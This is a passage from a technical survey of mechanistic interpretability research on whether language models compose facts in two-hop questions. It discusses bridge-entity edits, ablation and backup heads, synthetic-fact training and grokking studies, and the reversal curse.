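| B1 after the edit | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B2 after the edit | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits change the class to A. The edit to B2 works through unit 1, which the network also uses for A1, while the edit to B1 works through unit 3, which no natural state activates. The answers alone don't show this difference.

One safeguard is to move the edited state to the nearest mixture of natural class A states. This cancels the misleading result for B1, but it also cancels the result for B2, because both edited states move to the midpoint between A1 and A2, which has a sum of 0. The safeguard therefore doesn't show which pathway an edit used.

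A hidden pathway can also affect later behaviour. In an extended version of the network, a context signal normally has to exceed 1 to produce a third class, C, but after the edit to B1, a signal of 0.75 is enough. An edit that looks clean in one context can therefore fail in another.

Grant and colleagues' main remedy is to add a penalty to DAS for unnatural states. The penalty pulls each edited state towards the average of natural states with the intended values. For a Dallas question edited to Florida, the target would be the average state on real questions about Florida's capital. On Alpaca, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering IIA. On an artificial task, directions trained with only the penalty transferred better to classes that the search had not used.

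The researchers say that this lowers the risk of using hidden pathways but doesn't eliminate it. For two-hop questions, the target can also make the edit less selective. In later layers, the average state for Florida's capital may already contain "Tallahassee", so pulling the edit towards that state could insert the answer. The second version of the penalty acts only along the directions assigned to each variable, which should reduce this problem if those directions don't contain the answer.

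*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, automatically flags an edited state that lies more than two standard deviations from the natural ones. It then classes the flagged edit as harmful if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference between the runs. But an edit that works through the model's normal route should also have a large effect, so this rule can reject good evidence. A distance check can also miss a misleading edit, since Tanyel and Ayvaz note that a DAS edit can activate a hidden pathway even though it is never larger than the natural difference between the two runs.

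### When removing a cause changes nothing

Removing part of a model avoids inserting a value that could activate another route, but it can hide a route that the model does use. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, relates this to a problem in the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so it would still have broken if only one of them had thrown. If a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, neither throw caused the bottle to break.

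In a network with overdetermination, two neurons might each be able to raise a third to its maximum of 5. Removing either neuron alone leaves the third at 5, while removing both lowers it to 0. A researcher who removes neurons one at a time will miss both causes. Mueller recommends testing combinations of components and activating components where they are normally inactive.

Mueller acknowledges that researchers had not yet found this kind of simultaneous overdetermination in large language models. More often, the effects of components add up, so removing any one of them has some effect. But they had found a related case, preemption, as when Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's rock, which would otherwise have broken it. In GPT-2 Small, certain attention heads copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence. When researchers remove these heads, others appear to take over the copying, which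 is called backup behaviour.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows that removing heads one at a time can miss backup heads. When the study ranked heads by the effect of removing each one alone, a known backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a random ranking. When the study first removed the three main heads and ranked the others by how much the effect of removing each one grew, this rose to 94%.

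The name "backup" suggests that these components switch on when something fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose a different explanation. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. They then changed the signal in these neurons gradually, from its normal value (λ = 1) through neutral (λ = 0) to its value for the opposite statement (λ = −1). For each of 81 later parts of the models, they fitted a straight line:

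contribution to the correct verdict = own contribution + γ × λ

Of the 81 parts, 68 changed steadily with the signal, and the fitted lines predicted intermediate values fairly well. A part that switches on only after a loss should instead stay flat and then rise. For 52 of the parts, γ was negative, so they opposed the main signal more as it grew stronger, even before anything was removed.

Suppose the main route adds 4 points to the right answer, and a counterweight with γ = −1 and no contribution of its own subtracts 1. Removing the main signal takes away the 4 points but also stops the counterweight from subtracting 1, so the score falls by only 3. The smaller drop looks like repair, although no second route has started. In the task with Mary and John, seven of the ten heads that the researchers could test fitted the same pattern, and all seven were counterweights.

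The 52 to 16 split between negative and positive slopes may not be typical, because the researchers selected parts linked to words about truth and falsity. They also didn't test two-hop questions. Still, their result means a small loss after deleting a bridge entity can understate how much the bridge contributed.

### Why a two-hop claim needs both tests

Inserting a bridge entity tests whether it is sufficient to produce an answer. If replacing Texas with Florida makes the model answer "Tallahassee", Florida is sufficient in this setting. To test whether the bridge is also necessary, researchers can remove it. If the model then stops answering "Austin", its normal answer depends on Texas.

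An inserted value may act through a dormant route, so sufficiency alone doesn't establish the same-route premise. Necessity alone doesn't show that the bridge value determines the answer. The model might need the hidden state containing "Texas" to process the question as one about a place, then take the capital from a joint table keyed on Dallas. Removing that hidden state would prevent the correct answer, but changing its value to "Florida" would not produce "Tallahassee".

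*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls for both kinds of evidence, along with tests of whether a simpler replacement for the proposed mechanism preserves the behaviour and whether the result holds on new examples. Huang and Wang's flag experiments show why both kinds of evidence matter. Inserting the country was usually enough to restore the capital, but the model could usually name the capital without it.

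Testing each hop separately is not enough either. Mueller gives the example of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards her, ducks and survives. She ducks because of the boulder and survives because she ducks, but her survival doesn't depend on the boulder, because she would also have lived if it had never moved. In a two-hop question, changing Dallas to Miami might raise the model's "Florida" signal by 1 unit, while the answer changes only if a researcher raises it by 4. Each hop passes its own test, but changing the city raises the signal too little to change the answer.

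### Telling the routes apart

A model needs a "capital of" step to answer one-hop questions, so finding that step is no evidence that the model uses it for the Dallas question. A researcher can test this by finding the components that produce "Austin" for "The capital of Texas is", then disabling them during the Dallas question. If Austin's score barely changes, the model probably has another route to the answer. The researcher should also disable the likely backup components, because a small change could mean that one of them has compensated.

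What an edit shows also depends on its strength and location. Suppose a researcher replaces the model's representation of Texas with one of Florida, in the same part of the model's internal state and as strong as a real question about Florida would produce. If the "capital of" step treats the two U.S. states alike, it can produce "Tallahassee" after the edit only if it was contributing to "Austin" before. That inference fails if she makes the Florida representation five times as strong, or puts it where the model would not normally represent a U.S. state.

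She can also change the head entity while holding the bridge fixed. She replaces Dallas with Miami in the question but keeps the internal representation of Texas at its value from the Dallas run. A composing model should still answer "Austin", while a model using a joint table should answer "Tallahassee". The table shows the expected results if each edit changes only its target.

| How the model normally gets "Austin" | Replace Texas with Florida at natural strength | Remove Texas everywhere | Replace Dallas with Miami but hold Texas fixed |
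|---|---|---|---|
| Composition | Tallahassee | Loses Austin | Austin |
| Shortcut, with composition dormant | Austin | Keeps Austin | Tallahassee |
| Composition, with a shortcut as backup | Tallahassee | Keeps Austin | Austin |
| Both, each sufficient alone | Whichever route is stronger | Keeps Austin | Whichever route is stronger |

The answer survives the removal of Texas in three of the four cases, so its survival doesn't prove that the model was using a shortcut. If removing both Texas and the suspected shortcut destroys the answer, but removing either alone does not, the model has two sufficient routes. To find out whether one is only a backup, the researcher has to measure what each contributes before removing anything.

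The dormant-route objection is stronger against some edits to Claude than others. Lindsey and colleagues set features to multiples of their usual values, which could have activated a route that Claude 3.5 Haiku hardly used. Gurnee and colleagues' ordinary lens swaps exchange amounts already in the state, so the objection has a harder time explaining their successes. The swaps can still create an unnatural combination, however, and the trials that succeeded only at double strength are more open to the objection. Repeating the swaps with the head entity changed and the bridge held fixed would test the objection directly.

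## Models trained on facts that were kept apart

Outside researchers rarely know which facts appeared together in a commercial model's training data, so a correct answer could come from a stored pair. They can remove this doubt by inventing the facts and controlling how a model learns them. Suppose a model learns that Lubbock is in Texas and that the flower of Texas is the bluebonnet, but no training text uses the two facts together. The shared-second-step premise requires a second step that works on any bridge entity. A model with such a step should still be able to name the flower of Lubbock's state.

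In such experiments, a fact is practised if the training data include two-hop questions that depend on it, and isolated if the model only sees it on its own. Most train a model on both kinds of fact and then test it on two-hop questions that depend on the isolated ones.

### Invented marriages and birthplaces

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. They invented 693 triplets, each with a person, their spouse and the spouse's city of birth. In one triplet, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in the city of Showing. The two facts always appeared in separate documents. The researchers worded every question and answer in 30 ways so that the models would learn more than a single sentence.

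For 450 triplets, the training data also included the two-hop question, which asks where the first person's spouse was born. Some answers spelled out the steps, and others gave only the city. For the remaining 243 triplets, the training data included only the single facts, and the researchers kept the two-hop questions for the test.

The models recalled the individual facts perfectly. They also did well on the held-out two-hop questions when they could write out the steps, but their accuracy was at chance when they had to answer immediately. A model can choose the wrong city and still give the correct one a relatively high probability, so the researchers checked the probabilities in Llama and Qwen. The correct city was hardly more probable than a city taken from another question.

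The low accuracy doesn't seem to come from the models storing the second fact in layers below the one where the bridge appears. If storage were random, about half of the pairs would be in the right order, and accuracy should have been around 50%. To test this explanation, the researchers taught Llama the first facts by changing only its layers up to 12 and the second facts by changing only layers 12 to 24. They then trained all the layers on two-hop questions, but accuracy stayed close to chance.

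They also tried to make Llama represent the bridge entity, by adding a second term to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = usual loss on the text + c × loss on the bridge

The new term was large if the logit lens did not show "Hay" at layer 10 at the end of the phrase for Russ's spouse. In another version, it was large if the vector there did not resemble the model's input vector for "Hay". Llama learned to represent the bridge for the practised triplets but not for the held-out ones, and its two-hop accuracy did not improve. The new term also did not reward later layers for using the bridge, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened if the model had formed one properly.

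### Spurious failures and spurious successes

The same models could answer some two-hop questions when the two facts appeared in the same training document. Balesni and colleagues suggest that the models then learn to predict the city directly from the first person's name. If so, they are using joint lookup, and their success is little evidence of a shared second step. Llama also had some success without any training when the prompt stated both facts, but it didn't have to recall either one from its weights.

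Their last experiment is more informative. They taught Llama about 20 invented first facts at a time, such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala", and relied on the model's existing knowledge for the second fact, in this case that Martin Odersky created Scala. Across 17 such datasets, Llama recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions immediately, a little under a third of the share it could have answered by combining the facts it recalled.

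No training text could have linked an invented person to Odersky, so joint lookup can't explain these answers. The researchers conclude that shortcuts are impossible here and that language models are undeniably capable of latent two-hop reasoning. But additive association remains possible, because a model could connect the person with Scala and add "creators of programming languages". In another example, Hassan-Virtanen's country of birth is Finland, which a model could predict from the surname.

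The researchers warn that a model can answer real questions correctly without composing facts, if it memorised the answers or used a shortcut. It can also fail despite being able to compose facts, if the experiment differs too much from the way models normally learn. If the researchers had stopped after the 693 triplets, they might have concluded that Llama cannot compose facts at all. Each bridge in those triplets was a person who appeared in only two facts, whereas a model learns a great deal about a real country or programming language.

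How a model represents the bridge also seems to matter for facts that researchers add after training. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) compares several methods of writing new facts into a trained model. Some methods left the bridge's state reading as the old entity in about half of the relevant layers, and with these the model composed 18 to 36% of the time. The best method made the state read as the new entity in 84% of those layers, and the model composed 71% of the time.

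### What a model learns late

To control everything a model knows, researchers have to train it from scratch. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer model similar to GPT-2 on 2,000 meaningless entities, each with 20 facts. Of the 40,000 facts, 95% were practised and 5% isolated. In one run, the model also trained on about 270,000 two-hop questions, 7.2 for each practised fact.

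After about 14,000 training steps, the model answered over 99% of its training questions correctly, but at most 9.2% of new questions that combined practised facts. Its accuracy on those new questions became almost perfect only after about 50 times as many steps. Researchers call such late generalisation grokking. On questions made from isolated facts, accuracy stayed at zero even after 2 million steps.

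To find out what had changed, Wang and colleagues edited the model's activations on three-token questions, such as "Dallas", "state", "capital". They replaced the layer 5 vector at "state" with one from a run with a different first relation and recorded how often the model's answer changed. The edit rarely changed the answer when grokking began but did so much more often as grokking continued, although the logit lens showed the bridge entity, here Texas, at that position throughout. Early in training, the model therefore represented Texas but probably got Austin from a joint table.

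The researchers explain the change by how much each method must store. A model that memorises must store the 40,000 single facts and the roughly 270,000 two-hop answers. A model that composes needs at most 80,000 entries, because it keeps one copy of each fact in its lower layers and, in its upper layers, a second copy of the facts it uses as second hops. Training penalises large weights, which favours the method that stores less. If this explanation is right, more two-hop questions per fact should speed up the change. With 18 per practised fact, accuracy on new combinations reached 96.7% before the model had finished fitting its training data.

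The same account explains why isolated facts fail. They never serve as second hops during training, so nothing pushes the model to copy them into the upper layers. The account also implies that this model stores "the capital of Texas is Austin" twice, with a lower copy used for the one-hop question about Texas and an upper copy that questions about Dallas and Houston can share.

### Swapping bridges as a model learns

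Wang and colleagues counted any change of answer, so their edit can't show that the new answer was right. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, used a stricter test, called cross-query semantic patching, on the same kind of model. In the Texas example, this would mean copying the vector at "state" from the question "Miami, state, flower" into "Dallas, state, capital". The edit would succeed only if the model answered "Tallahassee".

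The vector at "state" can't depend on the later word "flower", so it can't encode the source question's answer in particular. It could still encode Miami, or all of Florida's attributes at once.

Ye and colleagues found that the model learns in three stages.

| Stage | New pairs of practised facts | Isolated first fact, practised second | Isolated second fact | Swapping the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
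| Memorisation | Fails | Fails | Fails | Almost never works |
| Early generalisation | Succeeds | Fails | Fails | Works with bridges from practised facts |
| Late generalisation | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | Works with bridges from practised and isolated facts |

The memorisation stage is the most useful for judging edits. The model answered its training questions correctly, and the logit lens recovered the bridge in 92% of cases where the bridge came from a practised fact, but swapping the bridge almost never produced the predicted answer. In this model, a successful swap was therefore a sign of composition, while a readable bridge was not.

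The internal states changed consistently with these results. During memorisation, the vector for an entity such as Texas depended strongly on the question that led to it. Later, an entity's vectors became similar across questions, first those from practised facts and then those from isolated ones. Ye and colleagues consider this similarity necessary but not sufficient for composition. In a larger, 1.5-billion-parameter model, each entity's vectors became similar well before accuracy on new combinations had finished rising.

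A test by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, supports this account. In a two-hop question, they replaced the bridge entity's vector with a vector for the same entity taken from a different single fact, and checked whether the model still gave the original answer. This would be like replacing the Texas that the model derived from Dallas with the Texas it derived from Houston. They also replaced the vector at the second relation with one from a question that had a different answer, so the original answer couldn't remain there.

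The edits had a low success rate early in training. With vectors from practised facts, the rate rose along with accuracy on new combinations of practised facts. With vectors from isolated facts, it rose later, along with accuracy on questions whose first fact was isolated.

### Why isolated second facts fail

In the Texas example, these models could eventually answer questions about a new city after seeing only which state it was in, but they could not use a new fact about a state if they had seen that fact only on its own. Ye and colleagues confirmed this by making sure that no training question used certain facts as the second hop. The model failed on test questions that needed those facts as the second hop, although it had seen them on their own and as the first hop. Its other answers did not get worse.

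Zhang and colleagues located the problem in the upper layers. For a one-hop question, the lower layers produce the answer and the upper layers only pass it on, but for a two-hop question, the upper layers have to combine the bridge with the second relation. Blocking the relevant attention in layers 6 to 8 had a minor effect on one-hop answers but reduced two-hop accuracy almost to zero. When they trained these layers to answer questions about isolated facts from internal vectors instead of words, the model became much better at using those facts as second hops.

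Looping is a more general fix. Zhang and colleagues made the upper four layers share weights with the lower four, so that facts stored in the lower layers are also available in the upper ones. The table shows accuracy for the standard and looped models on invented symbols, and for a looped model trained on real facts in ordinary language.

| First fact | Second fact | Standard, symbols | Looped, symbols | Looped, real facts |
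|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Isolated | Practised | Over 80% | 97% | 98% |
| Practised | Isolated | Almost 0% | 97% | 79% |
| Isolated | Isolated | Almost 0% | 84% | 66% |

Zhang and Chen's looped transformer did much worse, but their test was harder because the bridge entity had never appeared in a two-hop question. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, practised and isolated facts involved the same entities, so a model could learn from questions about Texas's capital to use Texas as a bridge before it had to use the isolated fact about the state's flower.

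A standard model can also learn to use isolated facts if it sees them in a suitable form. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) added extra copies of the single facts with a meaningless token that moved the relation to where the second relation appears in a two-hop question. The model trained on no two-hop questions about isolated facts, but it eventually answered all of them correctly, while the accuracy of a model trained without the extra copies stayed near zero.

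Both the isolated and the practised facts had to appear in the new format. When only the isolated facts did, the model still couldn't compose them. Without any two-hop training questions, it couldn't compose the practised facts either. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the practised facts connect the new format to the second step the model has already learned. Their main experiments used only 200 entities, so the method may not carry over to ordinary text.

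### Biographies and birth years

Karmim, Marti and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, moved the test from symbols to English. They wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people and gave each person a friend and an enemy, which allows questions such as when someone's closest friend was born. One group of people also appeared in texts that combined two facts, while the other group never appeared in such texts, even as the person linking the two facts.

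A small GPT-2 model pretrained only on single facts answered 97% of one-hop questions about the second group but 1% of two-hop questions. Models up to six times as large did no better. The researchers then tried nine ways of adding other kinds of text to the training data, most of which combined facts about the first group. Two-hop accuracy rose to as much as 83% for that group but never exceeded 2% for the second.

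Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations about particular people instead of a reusable method. Even for the first group, the 83% doesn't show that the models composed facts, because some of the added texts stated combined facts outright and the models may have remembered them. Naming the bridge in these texts made the bridge easier to read from the model's internal states, but adding texts that always named it left two-hop accuracy unchanged at 8%. Each question for the second group combined two isolated facts, so the result doesn't show how the models would do if only one were isolated. The symbolic experiments suggest they might have done better on questions that combined an isolated first fact with a practised second one.

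Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested larger models trained on ordinary web text. He put the facts in the prompt so that the models didn't have to recall them. The prompt gives three people's birth years, for example that Ann was born in 1987, and then says that each of three other people was born in the same year as someone in the first group. The model then has to complete a sentence with the birth year of someone in the second group, such as Bob. Guessing among the three years gives 33.3% accuracy.

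Allen-Zhu trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on one to two trillion tokens. When the prompt stated a birth year directly, every model could repeat it at least 99% of the time. On the two-hop question, only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did clearly better than chance. They scored about 50%, as expected of a model that works out a quarter of the answers and guesses the rest. Most of their advantage disappeared when he inserted 500 tokens of unrelated text.

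Chaining two facts is therefore hard even when both are in the prompt. But this experiment can't show whether a model uses the same second step for different stored facts, because the model didn't have to recall any. It also doesn't set a limit for today's largest models, since GPT-6 Astra can probably chain four or five facts from memory.

### Right answers without a readable bridge

A correct answer about an isolated fact is strong evidence that the model isn't recalling a stored pair, but it doesn't guarantee that the model composed facts. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) describes a method that trains a model to map each bridge entity to itself. The model can then answer two-hop questions without having trained on any. According to Venuto and Venuto, the paper attributes this to a direct shortcut from the head entity to the answer.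 The method did not work when they tried it on their own, more complex data.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, found another case in models whose layers share weights. They added two-hop training questions that used the isolated facts as second hops but never as first hops. Accuracy on the test questions rose late in training, as in ordinary grokking, but the logit lens no longer showed the correct bridge in the middle layers. The researchers call these models "fake grokked".

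They then taught their models 2,000 new facts. Models with a readable bridge could use a new fact as a first hop as soon as they learned it, but not as a second hop. The fake-grokked models learned the new facts but could not combine them with old ones, which suggests they had answered the earlier questions in a less general way.

However, a model can have a bridge that is unreadable. Ye and colleagues trained a model on two-hop questions without training it on the single facts behind them. At first, the model could answer questions about some of those facts, so the bridge could be read from its answers. It later lost this ability but kept improving on new two-hop questions. Swapping bridges between questions could show whether a fake-grokked model has such a hidden bridge, but He and colleagues relied on the logit lens.

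### Do edits and composition go together?

Clean edits would be much weaker evidence of compositional reasoning if swaps worked in models that can't compose, or failed in models that can. The table shows what each training study reports about both possibilities.

| Study | Does the model compose isolated facts? | What happened when the researchers edited the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Balesni and colleagues | Not when both facts are invented | No swaps reported |
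| Wang and colleagues | No | The answer changed much more often late in training |
| Ye and colleagues | Only as first facts | The predicted answer appeared once the model generalised, and almost never before |
| Zhang and colleagues, standard model | Only as first facts | A bridge from another fact preserved the answer late in training |
| Zhang and colleagues, looped model | Mostly | No swaps reported |
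| Venuto and Venuto | Yes, with the extra format | No swaps reported |
| Karmim and colleagues | No | No swaps reported |
| He and colleagues | Depends on the training data | No swaps reported |
| Allen-Zhu | Not tested, because the prompt gives the facts | No swaps reported |

No study has run the direct check, which would involve making the same bridge swap in two otherwise similar models, one that composes isolated facts and one that doesn't, and reporting success rates separately for practised and isolated second facts. The models that Venuto and Venuto trained would suit this well because they share a design and two-hop questions and differ only in the format of the single facts.

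The existing results offer evidence both for and against the inference. Swaps almost never worked while a model was only memorising, and none of these studies describes a model that composed facts but in which swaps failed. However, swaps did work in models that still scored almost nothing on isolated second facts. A high success rate therefore doesn't show that the model can apply the second step to any bridge, as the third premise requires. It may show only that the model can use the particular second facts needed for the swaps.

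Ye and colleagues break down their success rates by the source of the bridge, but not by whether the model had been trained to combine the second fact with others. If the upper layers contain no copy of an isolated fact, a swap that needs it should fail. Swap results would then be a good guide to the facts tested, but would generalize poorly to other facts.

The memorising models are also easier to detect than the kind a sceptic worries about. They had not yet built a second step in their upper layers, so swapping the bridge could not activate one. A large language model may have a working second step and still answer a familiar question from memory. Researchers could reproduce this by training a small model until it composes, then repeating a few two-hop answers until it also memorises them. If swaps changed those answers as easily as the others, a clean edit would not show whether the model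 had composed the answer or remembered it.

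## The reversal curse: facts that work in one direction

Language models often learn a fact in only one direction. After training on the sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", a model can complete a sentence about what Barrington directed but can't name the film's director. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) named this failure. The failure matters for the third premise because a second step such as "capital of" might be a general relation between states and cities, or just a list of one-way links.

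*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a fair test has to reverse the relation as well as the names. The reverse of "Dallas is in Texas" is "Texas contains Dallas". Texas also contains Houston, so a model that answers "Houston" when asked for a city in Texas is correct. The clearest tests use facts with one right answer in each direction.

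### Invented celebrities and real parents

Berglund and colleagues invented celebrities, so no earlier training text could mention them. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 facts that gave the name first and 30 that gave the description first, each in 30 wordings. The training data also included other facts stated in both orders, in separate documents, as examples of reversal. The table shows accuracy for the largest model, which has 175 billion parameters.

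| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is low partly because a description is harder to match word for word than a name. On the reversed questions, the models gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. A loose, two-way association from training between the name and the description should have made the correct name at least somewhat more likely. Additive association remains possible, but only if the associations run in one direction.

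When the prompt contained the fact and three worked examples, almost every GPT-3 model reversed the statement correctly 100% of the time. The models could therefore reverse a fact in the prompt but not one they had to recall.

The researchers also tested GPT-4 on the parents of 1,000 real celebrities. It named 79% of the parents, including Mary Lee Pfeiffer, the mother of Tom Cruise. When they asked for a child of each parent it had named, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts per question. GPT-4 might have been trained to withhold information about private individuals, but Llama 1 models without such training showed a similar gap.

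The gap between directions is smaller in more recent models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Of the facts GPT-5 could reproduce in their original context, it recalled 82.9% when asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse. Written reasoning cut the gap from 9 percentage points to 2. Many of these facts probably appear online in both orders, so the smaller gap doesn't show that newer models are better at reversing a fact they have seen in only one order.

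In multiple-choice form, the reversed questions were no harder than the others. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models store a two-way association but have trouble recalling it. However, a multiple-choice question includes the answer among its options. If the question is which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and Oasis is an option, a model can start from Oasis and use the fact in its original direction. A model with only one-way links could therefore do equally well.

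### Why training strengthens one direction

Training a model on "Alice's husband is Bob" adjusts its weights to make "Bob" more likely after "Alice's husband is". This step does not reward making "Alice" more likely after "Bob's wife is". Berglund and colleagues suggest that the update may add information about Bob to the model's representation of Alice without adding information about Alice to its representation of Bob.

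Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, proved a version of this for a simplified one-layer transformer. Its score for each answer is a sum:

score(answer) = ½ × W(answer, person) + ½ × W(answer, relation)

W is the matrix of learned weights. The relation raises or lowers the scores of all the wives or all the husbands together, so only the first term can pick out the right person. Suppose the model learns that Alice's husband is Bob and Carol's husband is Dan. Leaving out constants that don't affect the choice between two wives or two husbands, the weights are:

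| Possible answer | Question names Alice | Question names Carol | Question names Bob | Question names Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Carol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dan | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The weights from husbands to wives are the four zeros at the top right, so Alice and Carol get the same score as answers to "Who is Bob's wife?"

The zeros arise because training favours weights with a small nuclear norm, a measure of a matrix's size that is lower when its rows resemble one another. The effect is visible with one couple. Let f be the weight from Alice to Bob, r the weight from Bob to Alice, and s the weight from each person to themselves:

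nuclear norm = √(f² + r² + 2s² + 2|s² − f × r|)

With f = 1 and s = 0, this equals 1 + |r|, which is smallest when r = 0, so training leaves the reverse link at 0.

The remedy is to add sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which Ma and colleagues call an identity bridge. Other researchers had already used such sentences for two-hop questions. These sentences raise s to at least 1. With f and s both at 1, the norm is √5, about 2.24, when r is 0 but only 2 when r is 1, so adding the reverse link now makes the norm smaller. Ma and colleagues prove that the correct wife then gets the highest score, although no sentence states who Bob's wife is. The proof assumes that the vectors for "husband" and "wife" are exact opposites, so the model doesn't have to learn that the two relations are inverses.

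The remedy worked less well in a real language model. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 couples, and the plain sentences about names did not help. Accuracy reached about 50% only when they used sentences such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and repeated each original fact six times. This sentence nearly states the reversed fact, since the model also learns that Alice's husband is Bob. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the names were one-token numbers but 10% when they were three tokens long. The model also tended to copy the name in the question, answering that Bob's wife is Bob.

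Another remedy is to change what the model predicts. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on text in both normal and reversed order, keeping names intact. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models to fill in words hidden anywhere in a sentence. On their simplest dataset, accuracy on reversed questions was at least 99.5%. It fell to 0% when they never hid the first entity during training, which supports the view that a model needs practice at predicting that entity.

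Coda-Forno and colleagues also checked whether the model stores a single fact for both directions. The model's internal states for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a linear classifier could not reliably tell whether a shift between two states led from a fact to its reverse or to some other fact. The researchers suggest that the model stores the two directions separately, though they could still be connected non-linearly.

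### One entity in two roles

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, offer a different explanation. In "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone", the model has to predict Mary Stone, and her representation forms in the upper layers. In "Mary Stone's husband is", her name is in the input, and her representation forms in the lower layers. If the two representations differ, the model cannot easily recognise that the sentences are about the same woman. Similar names cause a further problem, because an update meant for Mary Stone can also change the representation of Mary Smith.

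Wang and Sun trained transformers on invented facts. The training data gave every fact about one group of entities in both directions, but facts about another group in only one. They then tested whether the models could infer the missing direction. The models learned to do this when each entity had its own vector in place of a name, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.81 to 0.98 (1 is perfect). Accuracy was 0.0% when each entity had a two-token name.

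They then used a joint-embedding predictive architecture, which changes what the model predicts. The lower layers turn each name into a vector, and the upper layers predict the vector that the lower layers would produce for the answer, instead of the answer's tokens. The name Mary Stone therefore has the same kind of representation whether it is the subject or the answer. This design overcame the reversal curse, but performance fell as the researchers added layers or made more entities share parts of their names.

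Wang and Sun greatly improved performance by adding a memory layer that keeps the vectors for different names separate. A standard transformer with the same memory layer still failed, which suggests that the mismatch between roles is the main obstacle. The solution requires knowing in advance where the model represents each entity and assumes that no entity has two names. Wang and Sun acknowledge that ordinary text doesn't meet these conditions.

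The two explanations are compatible. Ma and colleagues' theorem explains why a model trained only on forward facts forms no reverse links. Wang and Sun's results help explain why training it on other facts in both directions may not teach it to reverse new ones, as in Berglund and colleagues' experiment.

The mismatch between roles could also affect two-hop questions. In the question about Dallas, Texas is the answer to the first step and the subject of the second, so a model that composes has to get from one role to the other. If a researcher inserts a pattern that represents Florida only as an answer, the second step may be unable to use it, so the swap can fail even though the model composes.

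### Is a one-way lookup still composition?

The reversal curse may mean that models store separate associations and have no general relations. The two entries that Coda-Forno and colleagues describe fit this interpretation, as do experiments by Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*. They trained small models on facts about 1,000 invented families, withholding the facts about fathers and mothers for half of the families. Every model learned its training facts perfectly, but only some could infer the missing parents from facts about sons, daughters and spouses.

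In a model that succeeded, each relation behaved like a matrix M linking the vectors of two people:

score(subject, relation, object) = subjectᵀ × M(relation) × object

The transpose of the matrix for "husband" closely matched the matrix for "wife", and the product of the matrices for "husband" and "mother" closely matched the matrix for "father". The same structure therefore supported both reversing and combining relations. A model with the reversal curse lacked this structure, so the curse can be a sign that general relations are missing.

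It isn't a reliable sign, however. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, also trained small models on invented families. When given a prompt stating that A is the father of B, where neither person was in the training data, some models correctly completed "B is the son of" 95% of the time. Models trained on such a fact could also answer who A's son was, which uses the inverse relation but keeps A before B. They did much worse when the question reversed the order of the names. This suggests that word order caused the curse, not ignorance of how "father" and "son" are related. But training on more families made models better at reversing facts given in the prompt and worse at using the inverse relation on facts learned in training, so the results are weaker evidence that a single model can do both.

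The other reading is that a chain of one-way lookups is still composition. Someone can look up a name in a phone book to find a number and then call it, even though the book is little help in finding a name from a number. Similarly, a model can go from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin without being able to go back.

This reading better fits the criterion of a shared second step. If questions about Dallas and Houston both use the entry that leads from Texas to Austin, they share a second step, even if the model can't use that entry to get from Austin to Texas. A joint table could also contain entries for reversed questions without composing anything. Being able to reverse facts is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for composition. But the curse does limit what a shared step can do. A model that learned that Texas had moved its capital to Waco might still be unable to say which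 state has Waco as its capital.

People also find some things harder to recall backwards, such as the alphabet or a poem. This shows that one-way recall can coexist with an ability to reason, but the comparison is loose because reciting a sequence differs from recalling a fact. Berglund and colleagues also know of no human effect as stark as the one they found in language models.

### What a swapped bridge should do

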